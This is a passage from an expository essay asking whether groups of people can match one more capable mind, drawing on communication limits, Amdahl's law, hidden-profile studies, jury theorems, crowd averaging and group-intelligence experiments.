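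Some tasks therefore require a minimum amount of communication that neither intelligence nor organisation can reduce, as long as the information stays divided among the parts. This is a stronger result than Newell's, because he gave no reason why a group could not find a shortcut. But it is still a difference of degree, because the minimum is a number of bits, and a channel with twice the bandwidth carries them in half the time.

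The theorems also leave open how many of the tasks people care about are like comparing a billion diary slots. They concern the worst case, in which the two sets of information have no helpful pattern. Two engineers looking for a component that both have seen fail would start with the components most likely to fail, and would often find one within a minute. Nobody has proved that designing a rocket or discovering general relativity requires a lot of communication, and Hutchins's sailors found their position with a few dozen bits. Newell's conclusion would follow for a particular task only if someone showed that it needs more communication than the group has time for.

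### Distance and delay

People often assume that a brain's parts work together well because they are close to each other. Closeness does cut travel time, which is why Bostrom could set an upper limit on the size of a fast brain. But a message has not arrived until all of it has, so its length divided by the bandwidth has to be added:

delay = distance / speed + length of message / bandwidth

A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres. In that time, a signal in an optical cable covers about 2,000 kilometres. A signal can therefore travel between computers in cities 2,000 kilometres apart as quickly as between opposite sides of a brain.

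The second part of the sum, the time taken to send the message, causes most of the delay between people. A spoken sentence of 300 bits takes almost eight seconds at 39 bits per second, whether the listener is across the table or across an ocean. At 200 million bits per second, the same 300 bits would take less than two millionths of a second to send, so nearly all of the delay inside a brain is travel time. Moving two people into one office therefore saves hardly any time per sentence, though it may help in other ways, such as letting them overhear each other.

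Travel time matters inside large brains. In *Time Is of the Essence* (1994), Ringo, Doty and colleagues estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to cross between the halves of a human brain along a fibre of average thickness. The tenth of a second that Newell allowed for a deliberate act leaves time for no more than two round trips. A calculation that needs many quick exchanges will finish sooner if one half does it alone. Ringo and colleagues conjectured that this is why the two halves specialise, as they do for language, and that larger brains should specialise more.

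Thicker fibres carry signals faster but take up more space. In fibres with an insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness. If a brain doubles in width, a fibre that crosses it must be twice as thick to keep the delay the same. The fibre is also twice as long, so it takes up eight times the volume. A growing brain has room for only some of these fibres, so more of its work has to stay local.

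The conjecture cannot explain all specialisation, because canaries have tiny brains and yet one side of the brain largely controls their song. But if delay is one cause, large brains have part of the problem that firms have. Both save time by giving a job to one part and passing on the result, and both then risk leaving a useful fact in the wrong part.

### Facts that groups could share but don't

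Newell's argument suggests that a group should do as well as a well-informed individual when the facts are few enough to share. Psychologists have tested this with *hidden profiles*, problems in which the best choice is clear from all the facts together but looks poor from the facts each member starts with.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose one of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. The rest of the information about all three was neutral. When every student read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose A.

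In another version, the experimenters divided the facts so that A looked bad to everyone. Each student learned all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, a different two for each student. Each also learned all four good points of a rival, B, but only one of its bad points. Together, the four students still had all the information and were free to discuss it, but only 24 per cent of these groups chose A.

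Bandwidth cannot explain the failure. There were 16 facts about each candidate, so at five seconds per fact the students could have gone through all 48 in four minutes. Stasser and Titus suggested that facts known to several people come up more often in discussion simply because more people can mention them. If each member who knows a fact has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it, a fact known to one member has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, and a fact known to all four has a chance of 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 per cent. With ten members, the chance for a fact known to all rises to 97 per cent, while the chance for a fact known to one stays at 30 per cent. A larger group knows more, but it may spend a larger share of its discussion on what everybody already knows.

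Later research found that the effect is common. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. Talking face to face rather than through computers made no reliable difference. *Why We Still Have to Be Reductionists About Group Memory* (Pavitt) concludes more broadly that groups generally fail to pool their members' knowledge and that, on most tasks with an objective measure of success, they do worse than their members' combined potential would allow.

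These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the experimenters arranged the facts to mislead everyone. In ordinary life, widely known facts often point to the right answer. Poor sharing also explains only part of the failure. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, first gave individuals a misleading subset of the facts, then the complete set. Many kept their original choice even though they now had enough information to see that it was wrong, so individuals, like groups, can fail to use facts they already have.

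Group members can share more of what they know without a better channel. In an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), groups of three discussed a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about a different suspect. They brought up more of these clues when the experimenters had told the whole group who knew more about which suspect. The announcement took a few seconds and did not speed up their conversation.

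## Order of steps: work that cannot be shared out

Even if the members of a group could tell each other everything instantly, they would still have to wait whenever one step of a job needed the result of another. Miles illustrates this with two tasks. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each and then adding their ten totals. They can't divide a simulation of a thousand seconds this way, because whoever simulates the second hundred seconds has to know how the first hundred ended. Adding the numbers is a *parallel task*, since people can work on the pieces at the same time, and the simulation is a *serial task*.

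### Amdahl's law

Most jobs contain some work of both sorts. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part strictly limits how much time extra processors can save, and the same holds for extra people. Suppose that N workers can share a fraction p of a job equally, but only one person at a time can work on the rest. If the whole job would take one worker a day, the serial part takes 1 − p of a day and the shared part takes p/N. The speed-up is the original time divided by the new one:

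speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a report would take one analyst 100 hours: 95 to read documents, which colleagues could read for her, and 5 to write an argument in which every paragraph builds on the last. Here p = 0.95. With 1,000 people, the reading takes less than six minutes but the argument still takes five hours, so the speed-up is 1/(0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. No team, however large, can reach 20. A team of 19 would already cut the total time to ten hours, and adding 981 more people would only cut it to about 5.1.

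As with any serial task, the five hours would shrink if the writer thought faster, so the law gives no reason to believe in a difference of kind.

It also assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If the analysts had a hundred times as many documents to read, one person would need 9,505 hours and the team of 1,000 would need 14.5. The team would be more than 650 times faster, even though the argument at the end would still take five hours.

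### Throughput and latency in firms

Large firms mostly use their size in Gustafson's way. They have very high *throughput*, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, but they rarely answer any one question quickly. Miles argues that a firm can have superhuman throughput but not superhuman latency, because no system responds faster than its slowest component. This applies only to components that the answer has to pass through, so a slow legal department does not delay a decision that needs no lawyer. But if three managers have to approve a purchase in turn and each takes a day, approval takes three days even in a firm with 100,000 employees. A company that had to play chess at one second per move, an example from AISafety.info, could do little better than let its best fast player choose the moves.

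An organisation can avoid some of this delay by planning ahead. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace imagines someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can step in as quickly as anyone else could, but the company does no extra thinking at that moment. It had decided months or years before who should be in the shop and what they should do about thieves. Such preparation works only for events that somebody foresaw. Miles believes that corporations stay controllable in large part because they react slowly, since even governments can sometimes act faster.

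### Problems that may be inherently serial

Some tasks that look serial can be shared out once somebody finds a better method. Children learn to add long numbers from right to left, carrying ones as they go, so each column seems to depend on the one before it. But three clerks can add two 1,000-digit numbers in about half the time one clerk would take. One clerk adds the 500 columns on the right. The other two both add the 500 columns on the left, one assuming that a 1 will be carried over from the right and the other assuming that it won't. When the first clerk finishes, they keep the left-hand answer based on the correct assumption.

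This trick takes little extra work because the left half depends on only one bit from the right half. If it depended on a 30-bit number, the clerks would have to prepare for about a billion cases. Other tasks have a different shortcut. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet on a regular orbit will be in a thousand years, instead of calculating its position day by day, but nobody knows a comparable formula for the weather.

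Complexity theory, the study of how much time and other resources problems require, offers a more general way to look for tasks without shortcuts. Theorists say a problem of size n parallelises well if the number of rounds of work grows no faster than some fixed power of log n, while the number of workers grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Adding n numbers meets this standard, because people can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand numbers take ten rounds, and a million take twenty.

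The *P-complete* problems are the opposite extreme. A single computer can solve each of them in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. But if anyone found a way to parallelise one of them well, every problem that a single computer can solve in a reasonable time could be parallelised well too. The standard example is working out the output of a network of logic gates, where each gate needs the outputs of earlier gates. Most theorists believe that P-complete problems are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

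Even with a proof, large groups would still be useful on these problems. Suppose a network has a million gates in 1,000 layers of 1,000. Gates in the same layer do not depend on each other, so 1,000 people could finish in 1,000 steps instead of a million. A proof would rule out a method that finishes every network of that size in a few dozen steps.

Inherently serial problems would also be hard for brains. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so a chain of neurons has time for only about a hundred steps in half a second, as the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted in 1982. Whatever a person does in half a second must therefore rely on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. On longer serial tasks, such as a page of algebra, people take the steps one after another, just as a group would. The group is slower if each step goes to a different person, because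 explaining the work so far can take longer than the step itself. The group can avoid this delay by leaving the algebra to one member, but then it does no better than that member.

### Whether one fast mind can replace a group

Adding people to a task cannot always substitute for making one person faster, though the reverse may be possible. Grace finds three drawbacks to adding people instead of speed. The task has to be split up, the workers have to spend more effort communicating, and each piece takes longer to finish than it would take a faster person. For these reasons, she thinks one fast mind can replace a group. In her example, someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one.

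To see why the argument is plausible, suppose one engineer who thinks a thousand times as fast as normal takes over from a team of a thousand. She gets through the first engineer's eight-hour day in about 29 seconds, moves on to the second engineer's, and finishes the whole team's work in eight hours without needing any meetings.

Grace allowed one possible exception, the variety of knowledge and approaches in a group, but answered that one fast mind could vary its own. In the engineering example, if each of the thousand jobs takes a team member ten years to learn, the fast engineer can learn all of them in ten years, the same time the team spent training.

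Her answer works only if the fast mind also has enough memory. A thousand engineers can store what they know in a thousand brains, and making one brain faster does not make it larger. The fast engineer may also find it hard to try an approach she believes is wrong, while a colleague who disagrees with her would try it readily. A computer program could get round both problems by adding storage and by restarting from a copy saved before it had formed an opinion. So Grace's claim is most convincing for a mind that matches the group in memory as well as speed and can set aside its earlier conclusions.

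Some delays affect groups and fast minds equally, because even a mind that ran a million times faster would still have to wait for results. One participant in the discussion of Grace's notes mentions components that must be tested for days or months before anyone can judge their reliability, and drugs whose effects doctors learn only by following patients for many years.

### Simulating a brain by hand

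Grace's argument favours single minds, but the fact that people can carry out any computation by hand favours groups. If everything a brain does is computation, a large enough group of people with pencils could in principle solve any problem a brain can solve, passing notes to each other where neurons pass signals. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise that brains only compute, because he believes that human understanding involves processes no computer could reproduce. A commenter on the AISafety.info article sees no reason why a cleverly organised group of human-level minds could not emulate a greater mind, and perhaps even achieve superhuman speed.

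How much work this takes depends on how much computation a brain performs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the figure. He finds it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 would be. He stresses that the science is far from settled.

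Suppose that all 8 billion people on Earth each carry out one operation per second without a break. If simulating one second of a brain's activity takes 10^15 operations, they would need about 35 hours. Across Carlsmith's range, the time runs from about 21 minutes to 145 days. He puts the chance that a brain needs more than 10^21 operations per second at under 10 per cent. At 10^21, simulating one second would take about 4,000 years.

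One operation per second is a generous rate for a person doing arithmetic with long numbers. According to Popular Science's *All the Digital Data In the World*, the world's general-purpose computers carried out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, and doing that by hand would take 2,200 times as long as the universe has existed. If this means one person doing one second's worth of the computers' work, each instruction would take about two and a half minutes. At that pace, the 35 hours of work would take about seven months.

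These figures leave out communication, which may take longer than the arithmetic. Carlsmith warns that processors sit idle if a system cannot store the information it needs or move it quickly enough. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. Divided among 8 billion people, that is 1.25 megabytes each, about the text of a long novel. Each person would simulate about 11 neurons. If every neuron has 5,000 connections and fires once a second, each person would have to send more than 50,000 notes for every simulated second, which would take about six days to write at ten seconds per note.

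The notes also have to arrive in the right order. If the simulation moves forward one millisecond at a time, the people have to exchange notes a thousand times per simulated second. With overnight post, this would take nearly three years, and adding more people would not make it faster. Even with instant delivery and unlimited people, each round would need at least one operation. At one second per operation, a simulated second would take at least a thousand real ones, or about 17 minutes. The comment about superhuman speed goes too far because no organisation of people can take a step faster than a person can.

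At the 35-hour rate, the group thinks 125,000 times more slowly than the brain it is simulating. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. Simulating those years by hand would take everyone on Earth, working together, a million years. The group would eventually finish if it had no deadline, but no actual group could wait that long.

If people passing notes simulate a physicist who discovers a new theory, the system of people and notes has solved the problem, as far as capability is concerned, even though none of the people had the idea and most of them would not understand it. One could object that the group is only hosting somebody else's mind, since no member had the idea, but by that standard brains would have no ideas either, because no neuron in Einstein's head understood general relativity. Whether such a system would have experiences is a separate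 question, which the philosopher Ned Block raised with the example of a nation imitating a brain.

But the objection also shows how little the people contribute. If pocket calculators replaced them, the simulated physicist would think just as well, and faster, whereas SpaceX would design nothing if calculators replaced its engineers. The people passing notes don't use their ability to solve problems, so we can learn hardly anything from their success about what people can achieve by working together in the usual way.

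They also need instructions. Carlsmith says that the simulation must have the right software, which may be very hard to create. If the instructions describe Einstein's brain, the group needs an Einstein to copy. If they describe a mind better than any that exists, somebody has to design it first. The argument is therefore about what Bostrom calls indirect reach, because the group succeeds by building another mind, in this case out of people. Groups and single minds could still differ in kind in their direct reach if ordinary people working together could never have discovered the theory or written the instructions themselves.

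### What happens when people split up thinking

Evidence from real groups suggests that dividing up thought takes extra time and effort, though it is sometimes worthwhile. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known warning in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", now known as Brooks's law. Experienced programmers have to stop work to train the newcomers, the team has to divide the job again, and more people have to keep each other informed. Brooks called the rule an outrageous oversimplification, and a manager who adds people early enough may make up the lost time.

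His point about communication changes Amdahl's calculation. Suppose everyone working on the 100-hour report also spends six minutes talking to each of the others. With N people, the job takes 5 + 95/N + 0.1(N − 1) hours. The fastest team has 31 people and takes about 11 hours. A team of 100 takes almost 16 hours, and a team of 1,000 takes 105, longer than one analyst working alone. A large organisation avoids this by not having everyone talk to everyone else, but then two people who should have compared notes may never do so.

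The research organisation Ought studied *factored cognition*, the idea that people or machines could solve hard problems by breaking them into small questions that make sense on their own. In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relays on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle, then left their notes and code for someone who had not seen any of the earlier work. Only one person worked at a time, so the relays measured how much passing a thought between people hindered progress, not whether working in parallel helped.

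A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but solved only four. On one puzzle, a chain of 41 players made a lot of progress but failed because of a mistake in a single line of code, which no player found in ten minutes. Ought did not rigorously compare relays with solo work. The players had no practice at working this way, and 15 of the puzzles had five players or fewer, so some attempts may have failed only because time ran out.

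One participant described opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it, which suggests how a relay could fail with any number of people. If catching up takes eight of the ten minutes, each player adds two minutes of new work, and a 40-minute puzzle needs 20 players. If catching up takes all ten, no number of players can solve it. The same participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a clear next step that did not require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The number of people needed could therefore fall from infinite to a few dozen if somebody divided the work well, as those who stress organisation would expect.

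When people can work at the same time, harder problems sometimes suit groups better. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to rooms. Each student valued each room differently, and the aim was to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as keeping two students apart. Difficulty ranged from six students, four rooms and two rules to 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The experimenters compared 196 groups of three, whose members could chat and move students simultaneously, with 234 people working alone. They also formed imaginary groups by drawing three solo workers at random and picking the one who had done best on earlier tasks.

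Real groups achieved more per minute than the most efficient of the three solo workers on the hardest version, but less on the easiest. The groups lost about the same amount of time at every level by exploring too long and agreeing on an answer. The time they saved in finding their best solution grew with difficulty, and it exceeded the time lost only on the harder problems.

The groups saved elapsed time, not total hours of work. On the hardest version, groups of three finished about as quickly as the fastest solo worker. Their solutions were slightly worse than those of the solo worker with the best earlier scores, partly because groups failed about 14 per cent of the time to submit the best solution they had found, compared with about 6 per cent for that worker. The experiment gives no evidence that three ordinary people working together can match the quality of one more able person's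 solutions.

Other experiments suggest that a task's difficulty alone does not determine whether groups do better than individuals. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) found that the drawbacks of coordinating could outweigh the benefits of collaborating, even on complex tasks, when pairs of people classified images. *The Task Space* describes a broader test in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups nearly always did better than a randomly chosen individual, but they beat the best individual on only 5 of the tasks. They tended to do better when a task had clearly separate parts, although it mattered more whether people could verify the right answer. On the room assignment task, small groups' advantage over the average individual again grew as the problem got harder. On Whac-a-Mole, a game in which players hit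 targets as they pop up, groups did worse relative to individuals as the game got harder, perhaps because a target disappears before the group can agree on who should hit it.

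## Pooling answers: votes, averages and the best idea

A group can have every member attempt the whole task and then combine the answers, instead of dividing the task among them. This takes very little bandwidth, since a vote between two options is one bit, and nobody has to wait for another member's result. The gain depends on whether the group counts votes, averages estimates or picks the best idea, and on how similar its members' mistakes are.

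### Majority votes

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed, in what is now called the *jury theorem*, that a majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half and does not depend on how the others vote. A larger group is then more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote (if the number of voters is odd, so that there are no ties), and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows.

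If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of 3, about 75 per cent in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. Among 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, and that number typically varies by about five. The majority is wrong only if the number falls at least ten below the average, which is twice the usual variation. Programmers rely on the same effect when they ask a language model a question many times and take the most common answer.

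Under Condorcet's assumptions, a large enough group of voters who are each right more than half the time can match any expert who is sometimes wrong. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of about 40 is as accurate as an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and a vote of about 130 matches one who is right 99 per cent of the time. Voters who are right only 51 per cent of the time can reach 98 per cent accuracy as a group, but it takes more than 10,000 of them. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

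Real votes are rarely independent, even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never influence each other may still have heard the same witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. If one of them makes a mistake, the others are more likely to make it too. Votes may be independent if we consider only cases with the same shared evidence, because jurors who have all heard the same lying witness may still differ at random. But most of those jurors will probably believe the witness, so each is more likely to be wrong than right.

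Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's version of the theorem allows for this, assuming that evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the evidence points the right way, plus half of those in which it points neither way. Suppose the evidence is sound in 90 per cent of trials, where each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading in the other 10 per cent, where each is right 30 per cent of the time. One juror is right in 66 per cent of trials, 101 jurors are right in almost exactly 90 per cent, and a million would do no better. No number of jurors could match an investigator who is right in 95 per cent of trials because she sees through half of the misleading cases.

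The jury in this example needs better evidence, not more members or more bandwidth. A group may be able to produce better evidence. For example, if several doctors each run a separate test on a patient, a fault in one test need not affect the others. But something unusual about the patient's body could still make all the tests unreliable.

A bigger group can also be less accurate than a smaller one. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes an argument by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos about expert groups that face many easy tasks and a few on which most members are wrong. If members are right 80 per cent of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 45 per cent of the time on the rest, one person is right on 71 per cent of all tasks and a group of 11 on 83 per cent. Accuracy falls to 79 per cent with 101 members and to 75 per cent with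 1,001. A group of 11 already gets nearly all the easy tasks right, so adding members mostly makes it more likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

*Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) uses simple models and finds a similar effect when people can draw on several pieces of information, some of which they share. Accuracy kept rising with group size in only a minority of the environments studied. In the others, small groups did better because their votes vary more by chance, so the shared information does not always decide the result.

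Adding less able members can have the same effect. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time votes with two colleagues who are right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. They would do better to let the expert decide, if they know who the expert is.

### Averages

Groups that estimate a quantity, such as the cost of a bridge, can average their members' figures so that some of the errors cancel out. Let each person's error have variance v, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of n errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

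v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.1, 100 people are worth about 9 independent ones. A million people are worth just under 10, because m can never exceed 1/r.

Suppose each person's estimate for the bridge is typically wrong by 10 million dollars. The average of 100 independent estimates would be wrong by about 1 million. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.1, the average is wrong by about 3.3 million, and adding more people can't reduce this below 3.2 million. No number of them can match a consultant whose error is typically 3 million, so the consultant's exchange rate is infinite. The group would improve far more by reducing r to 0.01, perhaps by recruiting people with different training and sources, than by adding members.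 Its 100 members would then be worth 50 independent ones and do better than the consultant.

Communication can increase the correlation, as it did among the debating language models discussed earlier. If people exchange only their conclusions, their answers may become more alike without becoming more accurate. Exchanging their reasons can work better. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes an experiment in which half of the groups watched a video telling them to share their initial estimates. The other half learned Fermi estimation, which breaks a question into smaller estimates and calculates the answer from those. The groups that learned Fermi estimation had errors about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. In a further study, people who used the method alone did not gain the same benefit.

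According to the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin*, pairs who tell each other how confident they are do better than individuals at judging which of two faint patterns has more contrast. But one person can also get some of the gain from averaging, because the average of several of their estimates can be better than their best single estimate. One person's guesses presumably share more of their errors than different people's guesses do, so r in the formula would be higher.

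James Surowiecki made this kind of averaging famous in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *Collective Cognition* (2002), recommends the book but complains that it offers essentially one picture of how groups think, in which independent guesses scatter randomly around the truth. That picture does not fit general relativity, which physicists did not reach by averaging their theories of gravity. Shalizi thinks it makes science and democracy seem more puzzling than they are, because both depend heavily on how people interact.

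### The best of many ideas

A group that wants a design or a plan can collect suggestions and keep the best instead of combining them. A bridge made from half of one design and half of another would probably fall down. In Miles's simple model of this, the quality of each person's idea is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

The best idea then has an expected score of about 111 with 2 people, 150 with 100 people and 165 with 1,000. Miles quotes lower averages from a simulation, 107, about 125 and about 135, which fit a standard deviation nearer 10 than the 20 he states. His main point holds with either figure, because each extra person adds less than the one before. With a standard deviation of 20, the first 100 people raise the expected score by 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15.

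The gains shrink because very good ideas are rare in a normal distribution. The chance that an idea is more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The best of N ideas is likely to be near the point where N times this chance equals 1, so z is roughly √(2 ln N). For 100 people this gives 3.0, somewhat above the exact value of 2.5, but the formula still shows how slowly the best idea improves as the group grows.

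In this model, it takes 100 ordinary people to match someone whose typical idea scores 150, and about two million to match someone whose typical idea scores 200. If everyone on Earth contributed one idea, the best would have an expected score of about 228. The number of people needed is finite for any score, but it grows without limit as the score rises, as we would expect if there were a difference of kind.

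How fast the exchange rate grows depends on the assumption that the value of ideas is normally distributed, for which Miles gives no evidence. If the chance of an idea being worth more than x instead fell as 1/x², a hundred times as many people would find a best idea worth ten times as much. The exchange rate would still grow, but only as the square of the idea's value, and large groups would look much better.

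Miles thinks his model overestimates corporations, partly because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and partly because somebody has to pick out the best one. Suppose managers choose the idea they rate highest, and their ratings correlate at 0.5 with real quality. This halves the chosen idea's expected lead over an average one, so with 100 people it is worth 125 instead of 150. To get back to 150, the firm would need either much better managers or about two million people.

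### Ideas that nobody recognises as good

Miles infers that a corporation's creative and strategic intelligence cannot exceed its decision-makers' ability to recognise a good idea, a limit we can call the *recognition ceiling*. His example is from the 2016 match in the board game Go between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was so unusual that an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, but Miles credits it with more or less winning the game. He argues that a corporation would never have played it, because if one employee had suggested it, the others would have rejected it.

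A group can often test an idea, but the argument assumes that it has to judge the idea just by looking at it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He said finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check them in an hour, however unpromising they seemed beforehand.

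Experiments can do the same for claims about the world. In the 1980s many doctors doubted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Trials then showed that ulcers were much less likely to return if antibiotics killed the bacterium, and the doctors changed their minds. In a market, an idea can be tested even if most people think it isn't worth testing. If 99 investors reject a plan and one pays for it, customers can still prove the 99 wrong by buying the product, though it may also sell well because of luck or advertising.

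A group of Go players with enough time could also test unusual moves in thousands of practice games and keep those that tended to win. AlphaGo had improved by playing against copies of itself. During a match, however, the group would have to choose a move before it knew the result.

The recognition ceiling therefore matters most when tests are slow, expensive or impossible to repeat. A country deciding whether to accept a peace treaty cannot try both options. Even when tests are possible, somebody has to decide which ideas to test. If a better chemist finds a useful drug after 10 trials and an ordinary laboratory needs 1,000, the laboratory can catch up by paying for 990 more trials. The difference between them is one of degree as long as the laboratory would eventually think of the drug and can afford to test it.

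*Collective Versus Individual Induction*, by Laughlin and two colleagues, measured how well groups recognise good ideas. It compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems that involved finding a hidden rule. The groups did as well as the best of the four individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only as well as the second-best at finding correct ones.

### Kasparov versus the World

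In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then widely regarded as the best chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose each of Black's moves by plurality vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Miles uses the game as evidence that people cannot combine their intelligence very effectively when playing strategy games.

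The team played far better than its average member could have alone. Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. But we cannot conclude that 50,000 ordinary players together can play nearly as well as Kasparov. The organisers had appointed four talented young players to recommend moves, and team members analysed the game on a public forum. A few strong players may have found most of the good moves, while the other voters only had to recognise them.

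The voting rule may also have weakened the team. If 40 per cent of voters prefer one move and the rest split evenly between two better ones, the worse move wins. Voters with different plans may choose a series of moves that fits none of those plans, which is one reason to doubt that a voting group is always a single agent. The same people might have played better under another rule, so their defeat is at best weak evidence about what a group of that size can do.

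### Groups that beat their best members

Laughlin found better results for groups on a code-breaking problem. Each letter from A to J stands for a different digit. On every trial, the solvers propose an equation such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. The solvers then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. The aim is to find the whole code in as few trials as possible.

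Some equations reveal much more than others. If A + B = DG, then D must be 1, because two different digits cannot add up to more than 17. The ten digits add up to 45, so anyone who asks for the sum of all ten letters learns which letters stand for 4 and 5. A person who would never have thought of this trick can see at once that it works.

*Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) compared groups of two to five people with the same numbers of people working alone. Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals* reports that 760 students took part. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. They also did better than pairs but did not differ from one another.

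Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave a problem of this kind to 90 other students, who worked alone, in pairs or in threes. They allowed up to ten trials and counted a failure as 11 trials. Groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average. Wiley and Jensen also put the people who had worked alone into imaginary groups of three, and the best member of each needed an average of 8.5. Pairs needed 8.9 trials, no fewer than the better of two individuals.

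Part of the reason seems to be that members of the larger groups checked each other's suggestions. Sixty per cent of people working alone proposed an equation that repeated information they already had, compared with 53 per cent of pairs and 20 per cent of groups of three. The larger groups also chose more informative equations, which gave them enough information to identify an average of 1.64 letters per trial, compared with 1.18 for the best of three individuals. These figures are rough because there were only ten groups of three.

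These experiments show that a group can do better than its best member, even when nobody has special information and the task does not divide into obvious parts. But the advantage stopped growing at three people, so the experiments give no reason to think that 300 students could match someone who usually solves the problem in four trials. The results may also depend on how easily people can check an idea. Groups beat the best individual on only five of the broader set of 20 tasks described earlier.

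In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page proposed a more general reason for groups to do well. In their model, each person searches for better solutions until stuck, then a colleague with a different method continues from there. They proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group chosen at random does better than a group of the best individual performers. This happens because the best performers tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places.

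The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the result follows almost immediately from its assumptions. Hong and Page assume that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, somebody in the population can improve on it. A large enough random group will contain all the people it needs, whereas the group of best performers in the proof is in effect copies of one person. Everyone in the model also agrees which of two solutions is better, so the group always recognizes a better solution when someone offers it. The theorem illustrates how different methods can help, but it gives no evidence that real groups meet these conditions.

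### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a *general factor*, a single score calculated from many tests, which usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's results. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) looked for the same pattern in groups.

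In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation between groups, and the next for only 18 per cent. Groups that scored higher on the main factor, which Woolley called *c*, did better when they later played checkers against a computer. The correlation was 0.52, so *c* accounted for about a quarter of the variation in their checkers results. Neither the average intelligence of a group's members nor that of its most intelligent member was a significant predictor of those results.

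The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, found a factor of almost the same strength. Groups had higher *c* when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, apparently because the women did better on the eyes test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* warns that this test may not measure differences between people well, because so many people score high on it.

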